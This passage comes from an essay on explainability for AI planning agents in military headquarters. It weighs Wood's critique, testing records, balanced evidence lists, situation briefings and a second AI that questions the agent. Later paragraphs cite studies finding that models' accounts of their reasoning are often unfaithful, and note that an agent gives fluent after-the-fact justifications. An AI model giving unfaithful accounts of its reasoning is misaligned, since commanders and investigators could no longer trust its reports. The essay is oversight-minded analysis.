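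Wood argues that explanations are valuable mainly to the engineers who design and repair military AI, and much less to the people who use it in operations. Some autonomous weapons contain no AI to explain. For example, a missile that homes in on radar signals follows simple rules, and its user only has to predict when it will work. If a system acts without human oversight, nobody can read its explanations in time to intervene. If someone does oversee it, a short explanation may leave out the detail that matters, and a full one may take too long to read in combat.

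A poor explanation can also give false confidence. Wood repeats an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which an image-recognition system marked the parts of a photograph that supported calling the animal a Siberian husky. It marked almost the same parts as evidence that the animal was a transverse flute. Anyone who saw only the husky explanation would probably have found it reassuring.

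Wood's main concern is the effect on teaming. Commanders might think that a soldier trained on one explainable system can safely run another, or treat explainability as a formality to complete before deployment. In either case, handlers would spend less time learning the particular system they depend on. Wood, who owns a dog called Buddy, can tell six kinds of sniffing apart, including one that means Buddy knows there is food nearby and should be leashed before he finds it. Wood could tell a stranger that this sniffing is faster and more frantic, but the stranger wouldn't know Buddy's other sniffing well enough to make the comparison.

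Like the comparison with combat dogs, this argument suits a robot with a regular handler better than a planning agent, which gives advice. Buddy's owner needs to know how Buddy will behave, but the colonel needs to know whether the agent considered the culvert when it made this recommendation. A list of sources and missing data would reveal that better than long experience with the agent, which would recommend the north just as confidently with or without a report on the road.

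An update to the model can also make an officer's familiarity with it out of date. Wood could reply that armies should therefore keep one version in service long enough for officers to learn how it behaves. That would help, but officers also move between posts, and a newly arrived captain can read a list of assumptions on the first day, before becoming familiar with the model.

Wood's distinction between users and troubleshooters is hard to maintain in a headquarters. A planner who restores an option the agent dropped is doing some troubleshooting during an operation, and Wood grants that explanations speed up troubleshooting.

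The worry about box-ticking is harder to answer because it also applies to the itemised explanation. Once a form has a line for assumptions, the agent will always fill it in, and officers may stop reading it. The colonel could guard against this by sometimes asking an officer which assumption is weakest and why. Test certificates and handlers' courses can also become box-ticking exercises, so Wood's point is a reason not to rely on any single safeguard.

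### Alternatives to explanation

A testing record shows how often the agent has been right in similar conditions, which supports calibrated trust better than the agent's own account of itself. It is also the best aid to foreseeing failure, because it doesn't depend on what the agent writes. But it describes a class of cases, so if the agent has been right 65% of the time on wet ground, the colonel has a reason to doubt today's recommendation but won't learn from the record that a culvert has collapsed.

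An agent could also list the evidence for and against each option without recommending one. The colonel would see three lists, for north, south and waiting, and officers could add to them. Experimental support for this is modest. In a pilot study by Bansal and colleagues, the AI explained its two most likely answers instead of one. People were then less likely to follow it when it was wrong, presumably because they had considered the alternative, but they performed slightly worse overall than with a single explanation. In the main study, the AI explained the alternative only when its confidence was low, and this did not significantly improve results. Balanced lists can also mislead, because a hopeless plan with four points in its favour may look like a serious option.

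Another approach is to give people the facts of the situation before any advice. In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023) ran two online studies, each with 90 civilians, who decided whether to land a probe on Mars. Everyone saw charts of a proposed trajectory, and some also saw satellite positions, the weather and the angle of entry. They all made an initial choice before learning what the AI advised.

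In the second study, the AI was right only 60% of the time and failed in certain weather. People who had seen the conditions were significantly less likely to agree with it when it was wrong, but they still did so in roughly 40% of those cases. They also reported more effort. Srivastava and colleagues set no time limit and had no group that received an explanation instead, so the result doesn't show that context works better than explanation. It does support briefing the colonel on the river before showing the agent's choice.

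A second AI system could question the agent about every recommendation, including which options it dropped and what data it lacked. Neither fatigue nor rank would limit its questioning. Direct questions bring out information. When Mehta asked models afterwards whether they had noticed a hint, they answered yes in more than 99% of cases, though the question was leading and the models could still find the hint in the conversation.

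It would be less reliable at judging whether the answers are faithful. Young reports that three automated methods, applied to the same 10,276 cases, gave faithfulness rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints about what a user believed, two of the methods agreed barely more often than chance. The questioner may also share the agent's blind spots. If two systems each err 20% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong in only 4% of cases. But if both read only the brigade's database, neither has the three officers' facts, and their agreement on the north is very weak evidence.

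| Method | Judge the advice | Foresee failure | Redirect the agent | Answer afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing record | A starting point only | Best of the four | Little help | Shows whether relying on the agent was reasonable |
| Evidence for and against each option | Good if officers can check it | Some help | Good, since the options stay visible | Shows what the colonel considered |
| Situation before advice | Good, but takes effort | Some help | Some help | Shows what the colonel knew |
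| Questions from a second system | Some help, if it has other data | Some help | Good at finding dropped options | Leaves a useful transcript |

These ratings are judgements based on scattered evidence, mostly from civilians. The staff can also combine the methods. With 40 minutes at the river, they could brief the colonel on the ground first, then show the itemised explanation alongside the agent's testing record, and use a second system to check for omissions.

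Whichever methods a headquarters uses, its ability to answer for a decision later depends on the records it keeps. An investigator who asks the agent a year later why it recommended the north will get a fluent answer, possibly from a newer model that had no part in the decision. The headquarters should save the data the agent had, the model version, the full list of options and the changes officers made. An investigator can then rerun the comparison and see what would have changed the result.
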